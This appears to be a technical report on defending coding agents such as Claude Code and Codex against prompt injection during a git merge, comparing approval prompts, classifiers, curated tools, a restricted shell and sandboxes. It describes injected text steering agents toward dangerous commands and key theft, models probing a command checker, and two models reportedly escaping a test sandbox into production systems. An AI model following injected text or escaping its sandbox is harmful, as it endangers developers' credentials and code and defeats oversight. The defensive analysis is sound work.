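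OpenAI and Anthropic have both been moving away from asking people for approval. Codex's "untrusted" policy allowed only known-safe reads without asking and asked about everything else. *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (Vaughan, 2026) called it "impractical for long sessions". Three months later, *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had removed it. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends auto mode, which relies on the company's classifier, for long tasks and for "reducing prompt fatigue".

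For any single dangerous command, an approval request with even a 5% chance of refusal is better than no request, because without one the command would run. But a tighter list also changes how many requests come before the dangerous one.

Suppose an agent makes 200 reads in a session and then, because of injected text, tries to run a dangerous command. At the escalation rates from the test collection, the user has by then seen about 4 approval requests with Roo Code or about 62 with Codex. If each checker escalates dangerous commands as often as it escalated the 316 commands that were not reads, the chance that it escalates this one is 96.2% (304 of 316) for Roo Code and 99.4% (314 of 316) for Codex.

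| What happens to an escalated command | Dangerous commands stopped, looser list | Dangerous commands stopped, tighter list |
|---|---|---|
| A person answers, refusing 17% after few requests and 5% after many | 16% | 5% |
| A model reviews it and blocks 89% | 86% | 88% |
| The harness refuses it | 96% | 99% |

When a person answers the requests, the tighter list stops fewer dangerous commands, even though it flags more of them. This direction is plausible, but the exact percentages mean little because the calculation combines two unrelated studies. The recorded runs also suggest that the difference in the number of requests could be much smaller in practice. The 89% in the second row is the share that Anthropic's classifier blocked in the study with paid testers. A classifier doesn't get tired, so when one answers instead, or when every request is refused, the tighter list stops slightly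 more dangerous commands.

A reviewing model also has weaknesses. In one of Li's experiments, 62 of 90 attacks succeeded without any checks on the agents' commands, and 6 succeeded when a remote model reviewed them. That model took about six seconds per task, and agents finished 87 of 100 ordinary tasks, compared with 93 without checks.

The allow-list still matters when a model reviews commands. In auto mode, Claude Code applies the user's rules first and sends a classifier model only the actions those rules don't decide, so an overly broad allow rule can let a dangerous command skip review. Claude Code therefore drops the broadest allow rules when it enters auto mode, such as one that allows every shell command, and keeps narrow ones. Anthropic also lists read-only actions as approved without the classifier, although its page on rules adds that some read-only shell commands can wait for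 review.

Refusing commands outright, rather than asking someone to approve them, avoids approval fatigue. Claude Code has a mode for unattended automated jobs in which any command that would have triggered a request fails instead. The agent then has to find another way or give up. When Li tested Roo Code's checker with nobody to approve escalated commands, agents finished 84 of 100 ordinary tasks, compared with 93 without the checker. On basic development tasks, the six strongest models finished 33 of 36 with the checker and all 36 without it.

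A refusal probably hinders the merge agent less than that, because it can read the 34 versions without the loop. It would then request approval only for commands outside the short list, and those requests would be rare enough for a person to read.

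## Curated read tools and restricted command languages

Claude Code, Codex and the products Li tested all check a command and then pass it to a general shell. The fourth premise of the argument for broad access is that nothing less will work. A developer can test this by giving the agent a few functions that each return one kind of repository information. The developer could also keep the command line but process its commands with something much smaller than a shell.

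### Docker Agent's git tools

Docker Agent is a harness from Docker, the company known for its container software. Docker's *Git Tool* describes five read-only functions that it can offer a model:

- `git_status` returns the current branch and the changed files.
- `git_log` returns the hash, date, author and subject line of recent commits, 20 by default, and can limit them to one path.
- `git_branches` lists the local branches.
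- `git_show` returns a commit's message and metadata, and the number of lines added and removed in each file.
- `git_blame` shows who last changed each line of a file, as of any commit, for up to 400 lines.

The functions use go-git, a rewrite of git in the Go programming language, so they don't need a shell or the git program. None can modify the repository. Because the git program never runs, they also seem less likely to start a helper program from the contractor's zip file, although Docker makes no promise about helpers.

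These tools suit a review of recent work, but they would not be enough for an agent to complete the web shop's 12-file merge. `git_status` has letters for modified, added, deleted, renamed and untracked files, but none for conflicts. No function returns the index stages or lists the files in a commit. `git_log` has no branch parameter, so it presumably starts from the current branch and would miss the incoming commit that moved the retries. Even if the agent had that commit's hash, `git_show` would return line counts for `net/client.py` but not the line `max_retries = 2`. `git_blame` comes closest to reading an old file. It probably prints each line with its author, since Docker warns that it can expose file contents.

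Docker also warns about access and speed. If the working folder isn't a repository, the git tools look in each folder above it. If a developer tracks personal settings files in a repository that covers the whole home folder, an agent working in a folder below could read that repository's history. The rules that limit Docker Agent's file tools don't apply to the git tools, so a rule against opening `settings.py` would not protect the old payment key. The git tools can also be slow, because `git_status` rehashes the entire working tree and `git_blame` computes its full result before applying the 400-line cap.

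### GitLab's conflict tool

GitLab has a tool made specifically for merge conflicts. The original plan, GitLab's *Resolve conflict with Duo*, was for an agent to get the conflicts from this tool as structured data, edit the files, and use a separate git tool to commit and push.

GitLab's *Phase 1* estimated that the conflict tool would need about 50 lines of code and two days of work, because it could reuse the service behind GitLab's web page for resolving conflicts. The tool would also have inherited that page's limits. The draft code checked once for the whole merge request whether the page could handle the conflicts, and returned an error if it couldn't, so one conflicted binary file could have hidden the conflicts in every other file.

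GitLab has since released the tool and folded it into a larger one, `get_merge_request`. An agent with permission to push to the incoming branch can use it to get each conflicted file's text, with conflict markers, and the file's path on both branches. For `payments/charge.py`, the result would probably leave out the base's `timeout=30`, because GitLab documents ordinary conflict markers, without the diff3 section that shows the base version.

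Other tools on the same server fill some of the gaps. `get_repository_file` returns a file at any branch or commit, up to 2,000 lines or 32 KiB per call. `list_repository_tree` lists the files at a commit, 100 at a time. `list_commits` can filter by branch and path, and `get_commit` can return a commit's full changes. With these, the agent could follow the whole trail from `payments/retry.py` to `net/client.py`.

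| What the agent needs | Docker Agent | GitLab's server |
|---|---|---|
| The conflicted files | Changed files, with no documented mark for conflicts | Yes |
| The 34 file versions | No direct way | 22 by branch name, and 12 base versions only if the agent finds the merge base |
| What each side changed | Line counts, one commit at a time | The incoming branch's changes together, the other side's one commit at a time |
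| The files at a commit | No | Yes |
| Why a side made its change | Commit subjects, apparently only from the current branch | Commits on either branch |

GitLab's server has no tool for finding a merge base, comparing two chosen versions or reading several files in one call. It also can read only what developers have pushed, so it can't help with a merge in progress on someone's own computer.

GitLab's agents are mixed evidence on whether curated tools are enough. GitLab's *Implementing trigger merge_request_code_conflict* defines an agent that explains a conflict using five read tools and one for posting a comment, with no shell, but this agent only gives advice. According to GitLab's *Add 'Resolve with Duo' button to MR conflict widget*, the button that resolves conflicts starts GitLab's general developer agent and lets it choose its own approach. The original plan aimed for more than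 70% of attempts to succeed, but GitLab gave no success rate when it announced general availability in version 19.3.

### A set of tools that would cover the merge

Six tools would cover the reading needed for the web shop's merge. In the table, a "version" is a commit, one of the three index stages or the working copy.

| Tool | Parameters | Result | Limit per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list_conflicts` | None | Each conflicted path and its stages | 500 paths |
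| `find_merge_base` | Two commits | The merge base, or several if git finds more than one | 10 commits |
| `read_files` | A list of versions and paths, with optional line ranges | The text, with a heading for each file | 50 files and 100,000 characters |
| `list_tree` | A commit and a folder | Names and blob IDs | 500 entries |
| `compare` | Two versions, a list of paths, whether to ignore whitespace | The changed lines, or only counts | 100,000 characters |
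| `search_history` | A commit or range, and a path or some text | Matching commits with their messages, or matching lines of code | 50 commits or 200 lines |

The agent would make seven calls and use no shell. It would start with one call to `list_conflicts` and two to `compare`, which return everything each side changed in the 12 files. It would then call `find_merge_base` and search the incoming branch's commits since that point for `payments/retry.py`, which finds the commit that moved the retries. `list_tree` shows that `net/client.py` exists, and `read_files` prints it.

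The limits are round numbers that a developer could adjust. At four characters per token, 100,000 characters is about 25,000 tokens, matching the default limit of Claude Code's file reader. Eight of the web shop's file versions fit in one call, so reading all 34 would take five calls, which the agent could make in a single reply. When a tool cuts its output short, it should report this and give the position to continue from, as GitLab's file tool does. Otherwise the model may mistake part of a file for the whole.

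The harness should choose the repository at the start and never search parent folders. It should accept only commits in the history of the two branches being merged. Paths should be relative to the top of the repository. Symbolic links in the working copy can point outside it, so the harness has to check where each path leads before opening it.

Typed parameters also let the tools protect old versions of a file, which the command rules of Roy's group could not do. In `read_files`, the path is a separate parameter whichever commit the agent asks for, so one rule can hide `settings.py` both on disk and in Monday's commit. The other tools have to apply the same rule to their results. None of them should accept a blob ID as input, because the ID doesn't include a path to check. The rule still fails if the file once had another name that nobody listed. If `settings.py` itself has a merge conflict,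 hiding the file also prevents the agent from resolving it.

A developer could build these tools on a library such as go-git or have them call the git program with fixed arguments. Calling git makes it easier to match git's behaviour exactly, but it brings back the problem of helper programs, so the developer has to turn them off or inspect the repository's settings first.

The set can't convert a binary file, parse a programming language or run tests. It also can't combine results, but a harness could add programmatic tool calling for that. Questions that nobody foresaw are a harder problem. An agent might want to know who last changed a line, or what changed in a submodule (a separate repository nested inside the project), and the set has no tool for either. Microsoft's comparison with bash suggests that missing abilities can make an agent much less effective. For these rare cases, the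 harness could keep a shell that needs approval for every command.

### What each extra tool costs

The harness sends every tool's definition to the model with every request. If each definition takes 200 tokens, six tools add 1,200 tokens per request. Over 40 requests, with repeated text billed at a tenth of the normal price, the definitions cost as much as 1,200 + 39 × 120 = 5,880 full-price tokens, or about two of the web shop's files. That is cheap, but 85 tools of the same size would add 17,000 tokens to every request.

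GitLab's *Proposal* warned that adding tools lengthens each request, slows the reply and makes the model more likely to choose the wrong tool. GitLab later listed cutting its catalogue of more than 85 tools as a condition for fully releasing the server, partly to reduce maintenance. GitLab's *get_merge_request MCP tool* proposed merging six ways of reading a merge request into one tool, so the conflict tool lost its separate entry. GitLab keeps the old version working while users switch.

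GitLab's *MCP server development guidelines* illustrate the upkeep that curated tools need. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to tools. A review board considers each proposed tool before anyone builds it. Tool descriptions must not mention default values, because some agents running GPT models copied the defaults into every call and so added filters that the user hadn't asked for. Each tool must also declare which of its parameters identifies the project or group it acts on. If a developer gets this wrong, administrators' rules for allowing or denying tools never apply to that tool. Curated tools therefore need their own security review, though each tool can do much less than a shell.

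### How ShellPlan works

Models already write shell commands fluently, and a restricted command language lets them keep doing so. Li built one such language, ShellPlan, to remove differences in how the harness and the shell interpret a command. ShellPlan handles a command line in four steps.

1. It parses the line once into a plan, a tree that stores each command's program, arguments and redirections separately. If the line uses syntax outside the grammar, ShellPlan escalates it.
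2. It checks each command against a positive specification, which lists the options and the number of file names that a program may receive. It escalates anything that isn't listed. The specifications cover 20 programs, including git with six subcommands: `status`, `branch`, `diff`, `log`, `show` and `remote`.
3. Before starting git, it lists the repository's settings and compares them with a list of permitted ones, which leaves out settings for hooks, converters and other helper programs. It also checks nested repositories.
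4. It fills in variables and wildcards, checks the arguments again, and asks the operating system to start each program directly with those arguments. No shell receives the text.

An earlier prototype, which lacked the argument specifications used in the second step, let through 32 of 55 attack cases that misused permitted programs. The finished version let through none.

The third step deals with the contractor's zip file. If the git settings in the zip name a helper program, ShellPlan escalates `git log -p` in that repository but runs the same command in a normal clone. It also escalates git reads if the developer has put a harmless image converter in the repository's own settings. It would not escalate them if the converter were in the developer's personal settings, which it trusts.

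In plain notation, the grammar is:

```
plan    ::= command
          | plan ";" plan
          | plan "&&" plan
          | plan "||" plan
          | plan "|" plan
command ::= assignments program arguments redirections
```

The program's name must be literal text. Arguments can include variables, wildcards and command substitutions, and each substitution contains a smaller plan that must pass the same checks.

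Without loops, the agent would have to read the 34 versions with a single `git show`. The git specifications also omit `ls-tree`, `ls-files`, `merge-base`, `cat-file` and `grep`, but an agent can work around most of these gaps. `git status` lists the conflicts, and `git diff HEAD...MERGE_HEAD` finds the merge base internally. `git show` can list the names in a folder at a given commit, but not the blob IDs that help trace a moved file. If the specifications accept these forms, most of the web shop's merge is possible without extending ShellPlan.

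### What the two theorems guarantee

Li proves two theorems about a formal model of ShellPlan.

The first is that ShellPlan runs only what it has checked. If it rejects a line, it starts none of the line's commands and opens none of the files named in the line's redirections. If it accepts the line, every program it starts directly is either a command from the approved plan or one of ShellPlan's own fixed read-only checks. The proof is by induction on the height of the plan, since every command substitution contains a smaller plan than the one around it.

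The second theorem limits what the programs can do, provided that every program in the plan has a specification. The only other programs that can run are ShellPlan's fixed checks and helpers named in trusted settings. Apart from anything those helpers write, the only files that can change are permitted redirection targets, temporary files from sorting, and git's index when git refreshes it. Under a read-only policy, the only permitted target for output is the null device, which discards whatever it receives. The theorem depends on two assumptions:

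- Everything outside the project folder is trustworthy, including the environment variables, the user's settings and the installed programs. The attacker controls only the text the agent reads and the files inside the project.
- Each program behaves as its specification assumes. Given permitted arguments, it writes no other files and starts no programs except those named in trusted settings.

The second assumption is more doubtful, because it fails if Li has misjudged a single option. Li tested parts of it. ShellPlan matched the real programs on whether an option takes a value for all 1,213 options tested, after 9 mismatches in an earlier round. In 765 runs that combined permitted settings with git subcommands, no unexpected program started. These results support the assumption for the program versions tested, but new versions would need the same checks.

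The proofs also don't rule out mistakes in the code. Two audits of earlier versions found 14 security flaws, and a third found one more, which matters only when the policy allows writing.

Neither theorem limits disclosure, so ShellPlan may still let an agent print a credential file from the home folder.

### What ShellPlan blocks and what it costs

ShellPlan let through none of the 4,174 attack cases in six collections, though the perfect score is less surprising because Li assembled the collections and wrote ShellPlan. ShellPlan also stopped all 207 harmful commands from separate rounds in which several models tried to bypass it. In the product comparison, it escalated 19 of the 184 ordinary reads, about a third as many as Codex, and wrongly allowed none of the 316 other commands.

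Li then gave ten models the same harmless tasks with and without ShellPlan. Six were standard development tasks, and in the other four Li deliberately asked for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support. Nobody was available to approve escalated commands, so the agents had to rewrite them or use a file reader.

| Models and tasks | Finished without checks | Finished with ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|
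| Six frontier models, standard tasks | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Six frontier models, unsupported syntax | 24 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Four smaller models, standard tasks | 17 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Four smaller models, unsupported syntax | 16 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| All | 93 of 100 | 74 of 100 |

ShellPlan would probably be less disruptive with a strong model than the overall drop from 93 to 74 suggests. Of the 19 lost tasks, 15 asked for unsupported syntax, and the smaller models accounted for the other 4. The frontier models usually found another way to write the command. Still, 36 runs of six tasks is a small sample, and Li doesn't describe any of the tasks as a merge.

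In 48 recorded agent runs, ShellPlan accepted 343 of 456 reads (75.2%). It accepted none of the 108 reads in the 12 runs where every command began with `cd`, so Li suggests having ShellPlan track the working directory.

ShellPlan also has to produce the same output as Bash. It did in all 343 comparisons from the recorded runs, but a separate collection exposed a mistake in which a command substitution inside a pipe received no input. The command printed an incomplete result without an error. For an agent reading code, that could be worse than a refusal, because the agent wouldn't know that anything was missing.

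Li also replaced Codex's built-in shell with ShellPlan, connected as an external tool. ShellPlan stopped all five attacks tried under a read-only policy. However, its commands ran under a low-privilege account outside Codex's sandbox, so the sandbox could not have contained a mistake in ShellPlan's checks.

### Shells emulated over a copy of the files

An emulated shell accepts ordinary shell syntax but provides its own versions of the commands. Vercel's *just-bash*, written in TypeScript for AI agents, keeps its filesystem in memory. It supports loops, pipes and most common text tools. It can also read a real project folder while keeping all changes in memory, so if an agent deletes a file, the original stays on disk.

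According to an earlier README for *just-bash*, the shell can reach only the files it has been given and can't run outside programs, so a helper program named in a git setting can't run. The developer can also leave out the home folder, which protects the cloud credentials that ShellPlan might let an agent read. The newer version optionally supports network access and running Python and JavaScript, but a merge agent could read the repository with all of these turned off.

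The ban on outside programs also excludes git. An answer on BaseHub's forum, *Can I execute git commands with just-bash?*, confirms that git isn't among the built-in commands and suggests adding it as a custom one. The just-git package does this with a TypeScript version of git. Pkg Stats' *just-git*, a copy of the package's README, lists 37 commands, each with some of real git's options. They include `status`, `log`, `show`, `diff`, `grep`, `blame` and `ls-files`, but not `ls-tree`, `merge-base` or `cat-file`.

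The loop for the 34 versions could probably run here if `git show "$id"` replaced `git cat-file blob "$id"`, but it also needs the option that lists unmerged entries, which just-git may not support. The package has typed functions for some of the missing commands, including one that reads a file at a commit, and a developer could turn these into tools.

just-git can also commit and push. A commit made in memory does no harm to the real project, but a push could reach a server if the developer has allowed network access. The package lets a developer reject commands before they run, and Pkg Stats reproduces an example that blocks pushes. For a read-only agent, it would be safer to reject everything except a short list of reading commands. That is an allow-list again, but one that gets the command's name from the program about to run it, so there is no second parser to disagree.

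*bashkit 0.17.0*, another emulator, can report a script's commands, arguments and file writes before running it, so a harness can decide whether to ask for approval. Its git support is experimental.

The main drawback of an emulator is how much software it has to imitate. just-git's developers test it by running long random sequences of git operations and comparing each result with real git. This is a good method, but it can cover only the options they have written. just-bash is still in beta, and its earlier README warns that hostile input could overload it and recommends operating-system isolation where that matters. An emulator normally runs inside another program, so a bug that lets a script escape could give the script that program's access to the computer.

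## Sandboxing a shell that can read

Allow-lists, ShellPlan and emulated shells all depend on someone predicting what a command will do. A sandbox makes most of that prediction unnecessary because, according to Anthropic, the sandbox's limits hold even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests.

The same limits apply to every program the command starts. If the settings in the contractor's zip file name a helper program, `git log -p` may still start it, but the helper can't reach any file or server that git couldn't. Loops and pipes no longer matter either, because the loop that reads 34 file versions needs no more access than a single `git show`.

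### File and network isolation

File isolation limits which paths a process can read or change. Claude Code, Codex and the code editor Zed use bubblewrap for this on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Bubblewrap starts a command with its own restricted view of the filesystem. Seatbelt, a framework built into macOS, checks what a process does against a profile of permitted actions.

Network isolation limits which servers a process can contact. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the requested hostname against a list and forwards or refuses the connection. Programs that can't use a proxy, such as most database drivers, can't connect even to a permitted host.

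The proxy doesn't normally inspect encrypted traffic, so it can restrict where data is sent but can't check the contents. Anthropic warns that allowing access to a site as broad as github.com can let an attacker send stolen data there.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox must restrict both file and network access. An agent that follows injected text could read the developer's SSH keys and upload them if its network access were unrestricted. If only the network were restricted, the agent could still alter a program or startup file that the developer later runs outside the sandbox, where the network restrictions don't apply.

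### Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user or an administrator turns it on. When it is on, commands can write to the working directory, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. A few paths inside the working directory stay protected, including git's hooks and settings. The sandbox also stops commands from leaving behind bare repository files at the top level of the working directory. Under Joshi's conditions, the harness would check for these files before each git command.

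The limits on reading are much looser. By default, a sandboxed command can read almost the whole computer, including the cloud credentials in the developer's home folder. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block. A developer can block reads of the home folder but allow reads of the project inside it, because the rule with the narrower path wins. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* adds that commands inherit the environment variables of the program that started them, including any credentials in them. The developer has to remove these separately.

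The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's file reader, editing tools, web-fetching tool, hooks and local tool servers run outside it. If a developer blocks a file only in the sandbox settings, the agent can still open it with the file reader. A permission rule against reading the file is better because Claude Code applies it to both the file reader and the sandbox.

In the sandbox's auto-allow mode, most sandboxed commands run without an approval request, but rules that block particular commands or require approval for them still apply. The loop for the 34 versions should normally run without an approval request.

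Commands can still run outside the sandbox in two common ways. If the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. In Manual mode, a person sees a request marked "unsandboxed", and in auto mode a classifier decides. But if an allow rule matches the command, the retry runs outside the sandbox without any request. One setting makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, and another, strict sandbox mode, turns off the retry.

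`git merge` fails inside the sandbox if it has to replace a protected file, for example when the incoming branch has changed the project's `.claude/skills` folder. In strict mode, the agent can't then offer a retry, so the developer has to run the merge by hand.

In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. At that rate, a session with 50 prompts would have 8, which should reduce approval fatigue. But the figure doesn't measure security. Anthropic called the reduction safe without reporting how many attacks the sandbox stopped, what the tasks were, how many sessions there were or how often commands ran outside the sandbox. The reduction is probably smaller now that a classifier handles most of Claude Code's approvals.

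### Codex and Zed

Codex turns its sandbox on by default, but the standard profile still allows broad reads. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that compilers and build tools need libraries and settings from outside the repository, so confining reads would break many ordinary tasks. OpenAI accepts that this may leave files containing access keys readable.

Codex also has a read-only mode. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes it as letting the agent inspect files but requiring approval to edit them or run commands. OpenAI's *Permissions*, which covers a newer system still in beta, describes a profile that lets the agent run commands but blocks them from writing. A merge agent needs the newer behaviour because it has to run git to see old versions. In both versions, "read-only" restricts changes to files but doesn't protect the credentials in the home folder.

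A custom profile can restrict what Codex can read, and *Permissions* includes an example that blocks reads outside the workspace and the system folders that common tools need. However, Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* warned that, as of April 2026, Codex could read almost anything on the computer regardless of its configuration. OpenAI may have fixed this since, but a developer who relies on such a profile should test it with a decoy file.

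Zed's agent has a similar sandbox for its terminal tool, described in Zed's *Sandboxing*. The table compares the three products' standard settings with the sandbox on.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where commands can write | Working directory and a temporary folder | Workspace and temporary folders | Open projects and a temporary folder |
| What they can read | Almost the whole computer | Most files the user can read | Most of the filesystem |
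| Git's own files | Writable, except hooks and settings | Read-only | Read-only, with no way to grant more |
| Network | Each new host needs approval | Off | Off until the user approves access |
| If the system can't enforce the limits | Runs the command without a sandbox | Refuses the command | May run the command without a sandbox and show a warning |

The row on git's files matters most for a merge. With Codex or Zed, a sandboxed agent can read the whole history and edit the conflicted files, but it can't mark a conflict as resolved, because that changes git's index. The agent has to run that step outside the sandbox or let the developer do it.

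Zed says openly that its sandbox doesn't cover the editor's own git client, the user's ordinary terminal or the language servers, which analyse code as the user types and may run parts of it. An agent could therefore edit a build file inside the project, which the sandbox permits, and the developer would run the altered file outside the sandbox at the next build. Zed advises users to review the changes before committing them.

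### A sandbox for the web shop's merge

General-purpose sandboxes allow broad reads because they have to support any task. The web shop's merge needs only the repository and a few programs, so its sandbox can be much tighter. The harness would work in six steps:

1. Make a fresh clone that contains only the two branches.
2. Start the merge in the clone, with diff3 conflict markers.
3. Run the agent's commands in a sandbox that can read the clone and the system's programs, write to the clone and a temporary folder, and reach no network. Pass in no credentials.
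4. When the agent has finished, produce a patch inside the sandbox, which is a text file listing the changed lines.
5. Check the patch, show it to a person, and apply it to the real repository if they accept it.
6. Delete the clone.

The fresh clone doesn't copy any hostile settings from the original folder, but it should have its own copies of git's stored objects. When git clones a folder on the same disk, it normally shares those files with the original to save space, so damage to a shared file would affect both repositories. If the original is a partial clone, the harness also has to download the missing objects before the network is turned off.

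The harness can often cut off the clone's history at the merge base. The commits that link `payments/retry.py` to `net/client.py` came after that point, so the agent can still follow them. If the developers removed the payment key before the merge base, the key never enters the clone. However, the agent loses the explanations in older commits, and a history with several merge bases is harder to cut.

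The file tools have to obey the same limits as the shell. With Claude Code, this means running the whole program, including its shell sandbox, inside a container or similar boundary that allows connections only to the model provider. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, instead describes tools that run every command from the agents Claude Code, Codex or Pi in a separate Linux sandbox, which can access only the folders and hosts the user allows. He has released three prototypes, which use WebAssembly, Apple's containers and a virtual machine respectively.

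The patch should show how the agent's result differs from git's automatic merge. Comparing the result with our branch would mix the agent's decisions with all the incoming changes. For the web shop, the patch would cover the 12 conflicted files and `net/client.py`. The harness can't reject every change outside the conflicted files, since the correct resolution includes the one to `net/client.py`, but it can mark such changes for closer reading. It should reject any change to git's own files.

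The harness must not run git outside the sandbox in the clone the agent used, even to produce the patch. The agent could have changed the clone's settings to name a helper program, which git would then start with the developer's full access. Instead, the harness repeats the merge in a clean copy and applies the patch there.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* also includes most of these measures. It lists three controls as mandatory: blocking connections to arbitrary sites, writes outside the workspace, and writes to configuration files anywhere. It also recommends confining reads to the workspace, keeping secrets away from the agent, and managing the sandbox's lifetime so that code and secrets don't build up in it. Deleting the clone after each merge prevents this.

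GitHub Agentic Workflows already separates reading from writing in this way. It runs agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on GitHub's automation service for tasks such as reviewing pull requests. According to GitHub, the agent runs in a job that is read-only and sandboxed by default. To change something on GitHub, the agent submits a request, which the system buffers, validates, and applies in a separate job that has only the permissions for that kind of change. A firewall controls which sites the agent can reach. But GitHub calls for careful human supervision and warns that "even then things can still go wrong".

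### What harm remains

The clone may still contain keys that developers committed after the merge base. Commands can't upload them, but the agent could copy one into a file that gets merged. The harness can scan the patch for anything that looks like a key, though it may miss one that the agent has encoded or split up.

Anthropic states that isolation also doesn't change what Claude Code sends to the model provider, so Roy's research group would have to remove its protected files and their old versions from the clone.

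The agent's resolution of a merge conflict may itself be harmful. Suppose someone has written in a code comment in the incoming branch that the refund limit is obsolete, and the agent removes the limit while resolving `payments/charge.py`. No sandbox rule would stop this edit, because the agent is supposed to edit that file. NVIDIA's guidance leaves the user to deal with such manipulated output.

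A reviewer has a fair chance of noticing the missing limit, because the patch contains only the agent's own decisions. The reviewer also makes one decision per merge instead of dozens while the agent works. But someone who approves prompts without reading them may do the same with patches, and a harmful code change can be harder to recognise than a dangerous command.

Returning only a patch removes one risk that OpenAI describes. An agent working in the developer's own folder could alter an installed package that git ignores, such as a code formatter. The change wouldn't appear in `git status`, and the developer's editor might run the altered formatter the next time they saved a file. In the disposable clone, that change disappears when the harness deletes the clone. Changes to tests or build scripts can still reach the developer through the patch and will run with full access once somebody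 accepts them.

### Approval should not loosen the sandbox

Li found a case in which approving a command also removed its sandbox. A harness should decide whether to run a command separately from how to sandbox it, so that approval never loosens the sandbox.

Suppose a developer allows `git show *` without realizing that some of its options write files. Inside the sandbox, the mistake might damage a file in the clone. If approving the command also removed the sandbox, the same mistake could damage any file the developer can change.

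An agent that needs more access should have to request it. Zed lets the user grant access to one host, or write access to one folder, for a single action or for longer. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can attach a list of hosts to a command. Anthropic says that if the classifier approves the list, only that command can reach those hosts, and only while it runs.

NVIDIA recommends asking the user about each exception every time, instead of remembering an earlier answer. For general work, this could bring back the constant interruptions that sandboxes are meant to remove. The merge agent should need no exceptions while it reads, so its harness can refuse them all.

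### Set-up, platforms, flaws and the network

Sandboxes take some work to set up. On Ubuntu 24.04, for example, users of Claude Code may have to install two packages and add a security profile before bubblewrap can start. A container needs copies of the project's tools, and OpenAI notes that reproducing a developer's laptop in one can be laborious. An agent that only reads and edits text needs little more than git and a few standard programs. Setup takes more work if the agent also has to build the project and run the tests.

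Support also varies by platform. Claude Code can't sandbox commands that run directly on Windows, so users who want the sandbox have to run it in a Linux environment. When OpenAI set out to sandbox Codex, it found that Windows had no ready equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap. Zed's sandbox also needs the Linux environment on Windows. Zed can't guarantee the limits on writing for projects stored on the Windows drive, although it found no way to exploit this weakness in its own tests.

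The sandbox itself may have flaws. Zed warns of possible bugs in both the operating system and its own code. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* recounts how two OpenAI models escaped from a test sandbox and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The article, written by the head of the software company Coder, blames a poorly built sandbox and argues that a properly configured one would have changed the outcome. Sandboxes differ greatly in strength. The weakest rely on settings that a process can ignore, while in stronger ones the operating system's kernel enforces the limits.

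That is a reason to choose the boundary carefully rather than do without one. Anthropic describes a dedicated virtual machine, which runs its own kernel, as the strongest separation. Running the merge on a machine that holds no credentials also leaves less to steal if the agent escapes.

Some merges need the network. If both branches have changed the web shop's lock file, which records the exact version of every package the project uses, it is usually easiest to let the package manager write a new one, which means contacting the server that distributes the packages. Tests may also need packages that aren't on the computer yet.

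The harness can often download packages before the agent starts. OpenAI says the cloud version of Codex has a set-up phase that can use the network and any secrets it needs to install packages. The system then removes the secrets and, by default, runs the agent without network access. For a merge, the set-up phase also needs a sandbox, because packages chosen by the incoming branch may run their own code during installation. That sandbox should hold only the secrets the package server requires.

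A new lock file depends on the agent's final list of packages, so the harness could generate it afterwards in another sandbox that can reach only the package server. For less predictable work, OpenAI lets its own engineers' agents contact expected sites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.
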